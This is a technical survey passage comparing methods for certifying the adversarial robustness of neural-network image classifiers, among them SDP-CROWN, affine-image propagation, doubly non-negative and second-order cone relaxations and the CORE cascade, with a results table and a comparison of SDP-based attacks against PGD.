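Bound propagation has handled the largest networks so far. It replaces each layer's activations with a linear lower bound and passes that bound back towards the input. It works well for $\ell_\infty$ budgets but poorly for $\ell_2$ ones, because it treats the units separately. In effect, it encloses a ball of radius $\rho$ in a box whose corners are $\rho\sqrt n$ from the centre.

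*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes of the linear bound and uses an SDP to improve its constant term. Solving this SDP by hand leaves a formula with one extra parameter per layer. For a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero and a bound with slopes $g$, the constant improves from $-\rho\|\min(g,0)\|_1$ to $-\rho\|\min(g,0)\|_2$. For example, the lower bound on $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ over the unit disc has both slopes equal to $-\tfrac12$, so its constant rises from −1 to −0.71, and the new bound touches the function at the edge of the disc.

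SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of CIFAR-10 images on a network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN, the bound propagation method it builds on, certified 2.5%. The setting was favourable, though, because the researchers had retrained the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, so multiplying the layers' constants was enough to certify 47.5%. The perturbations were also small, since the largest one allowed by an $\ell_2$ budget of 8/255 has a 55th of the Euclidean length of the largest allowed by an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

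The weakness shows on networks without this training. SDP-CROWN describes the possible values at each layer by an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, but a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and an aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be much larger. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape. This produces a large matrix condition, which the paper replaces with a stricter test that compares each diagonal entry with the weighted sum of the other entries in its row. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 32/255, certified accuracy rose from 9% to 39.5%, and splitting the hard cases as well raised it to 49%.

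### Adding constraints, dropping them, and saving the SDP for last

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) changes the relaxation itself. It writes each ReLU input as the difference between two non-negative numbers, at least one of which is zero. Products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so it also requires every entry of the lifted matrix to be non-negative. The resulting doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two of the paper's test cases. With a two-column factor $V$, the method recovered the exact answer in 95% of queries on random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units.

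The extra constraints make global optimality harder to check, because many sets of multipliers fit the same solution and the solver may return one that doesn't prove the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues search for a set that does by solving another SDP as large as the one they wanted to avoid. They leave finding a search that needs less computation, and testing on larger trained networks, to future work.

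*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear program and adds at most 32 products per hidden layer in its standard setting. Each product requires only a 2 × 2 matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that much faster solvers can handle. On an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, this method certified 52% of images and took 19 seconds per image. The full SDP certified 86% but took five and a half hours per image.

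The two methods work well together in CORE, a cascade by Maleki and colleagues. It tries the linear program on each wrong class, then the cone relaxation, and solves the SDP only for classes that remain unsettled. The cascade stops as soon as all three methods fail on one class. CORE certified the same 86% in 71 minutes per image, or 45 with a faster version of the SDP stage. An earlier cascade, which passed whole images rather than single classes to the next stage, took 92 minutes even with the faster SDP stage.

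The table collects results from these papers. PGD's figure is the most that any certificate could reach.

| Method | Network | Budget | Certified | PGD | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin factor (Chiu and Zhang) | MNIST, 200 hidden units | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 47 s |
| SDP-FO | CIFAR-10, 20,000 activations | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 32.8% | 64.0% | up to 3 h |
| SDP-CROWN | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | $\ell_2$, 8/255 | 63.5% | 72.5% | 73 s |
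| Affine-image, with splitting | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | $\ell_2$, 8/255 | 70.5% | 72.5% | 14 s |
| Affine-image, with splitting | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | $\ell_2$, 32/255 | 49.0% | 63.5% | 49 s |
| One SDP for all classes | CIFAR-100, fully connected | $\ell_\infty$, 0.001 | 87.1% | – | 35 min |
| CORE, faster SDP stage | MNIST, 500 hidden units | $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 45 min |

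The times come from different machines. SDP-CROWN took 39 seconds instead of 73 when its developers reran it in 2026. The percentages for the thin factor and the merged SDP count only correctly classified images.

### What carries over to the linearised attack

The thin factor and the first-order dual both suit the attacker's SDP, because they require only products with $Q$ and the SDP's constraints are simpler than those in certification. The thin factor is better for finding an attack because it gives the $V$ that random-sign rounding requires.

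Methods that exploit a network's layers don't apply to the linearised network. SDP-CROWN and its successor bound activations, and the linear model has none. Splitting the semidefinite program by layer relies on most products of variables being absent, but $Q_{ij}$ is generally non-zero whenever inputs $i$ and $j$ affect a common output. In a deep network, most pairs of inputs usually do, although a shallow convolutional network could be an exception.

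The modified relaxations can be written for the attacker's problem but achieve little. With only 2 × 2 conditions, each $X_{ij}$ can reach $\pm\varepsilon^2$ independently, so the bound is $\varepsilon^2\sum_{i,j}|Q_{ij}|$. In the running example this is 0.12, worse than the simple eigenvalue bound of 0.09. The row test from affine-image propagation, applied to $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$, gives 0.12 at best. The doubly non-negative version uses the non-negative quantities $\varepsilon + \eta_i$ and $\varepsilon - \eta_i$. When the objective has no linear term, its new constraints only require $|X_{ij}| \le \varepsilon^2$, which every matrix in the original SDP already satisfies, so the relaxation gap stays at 0.01.

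### Compared with gradient attacks

A 50-step PGD attack needs 50 gradient evaluations. Running 100 iterations on a thin factor with ten columns needs 1,000 products with $Q$, roughly the work of 20 to 40 such PGD runs. That is feasible, and less than the first-order attack ALMA needed. But PGD recomputes the gradient at every step and so follows the real network, while the thin-factor method uses only the linear model at $x$. An attacker who only wants a successful perturbation will usually do better to use the same computation for PGD restarts, perhaps starting a few from rounded columns of $V$.
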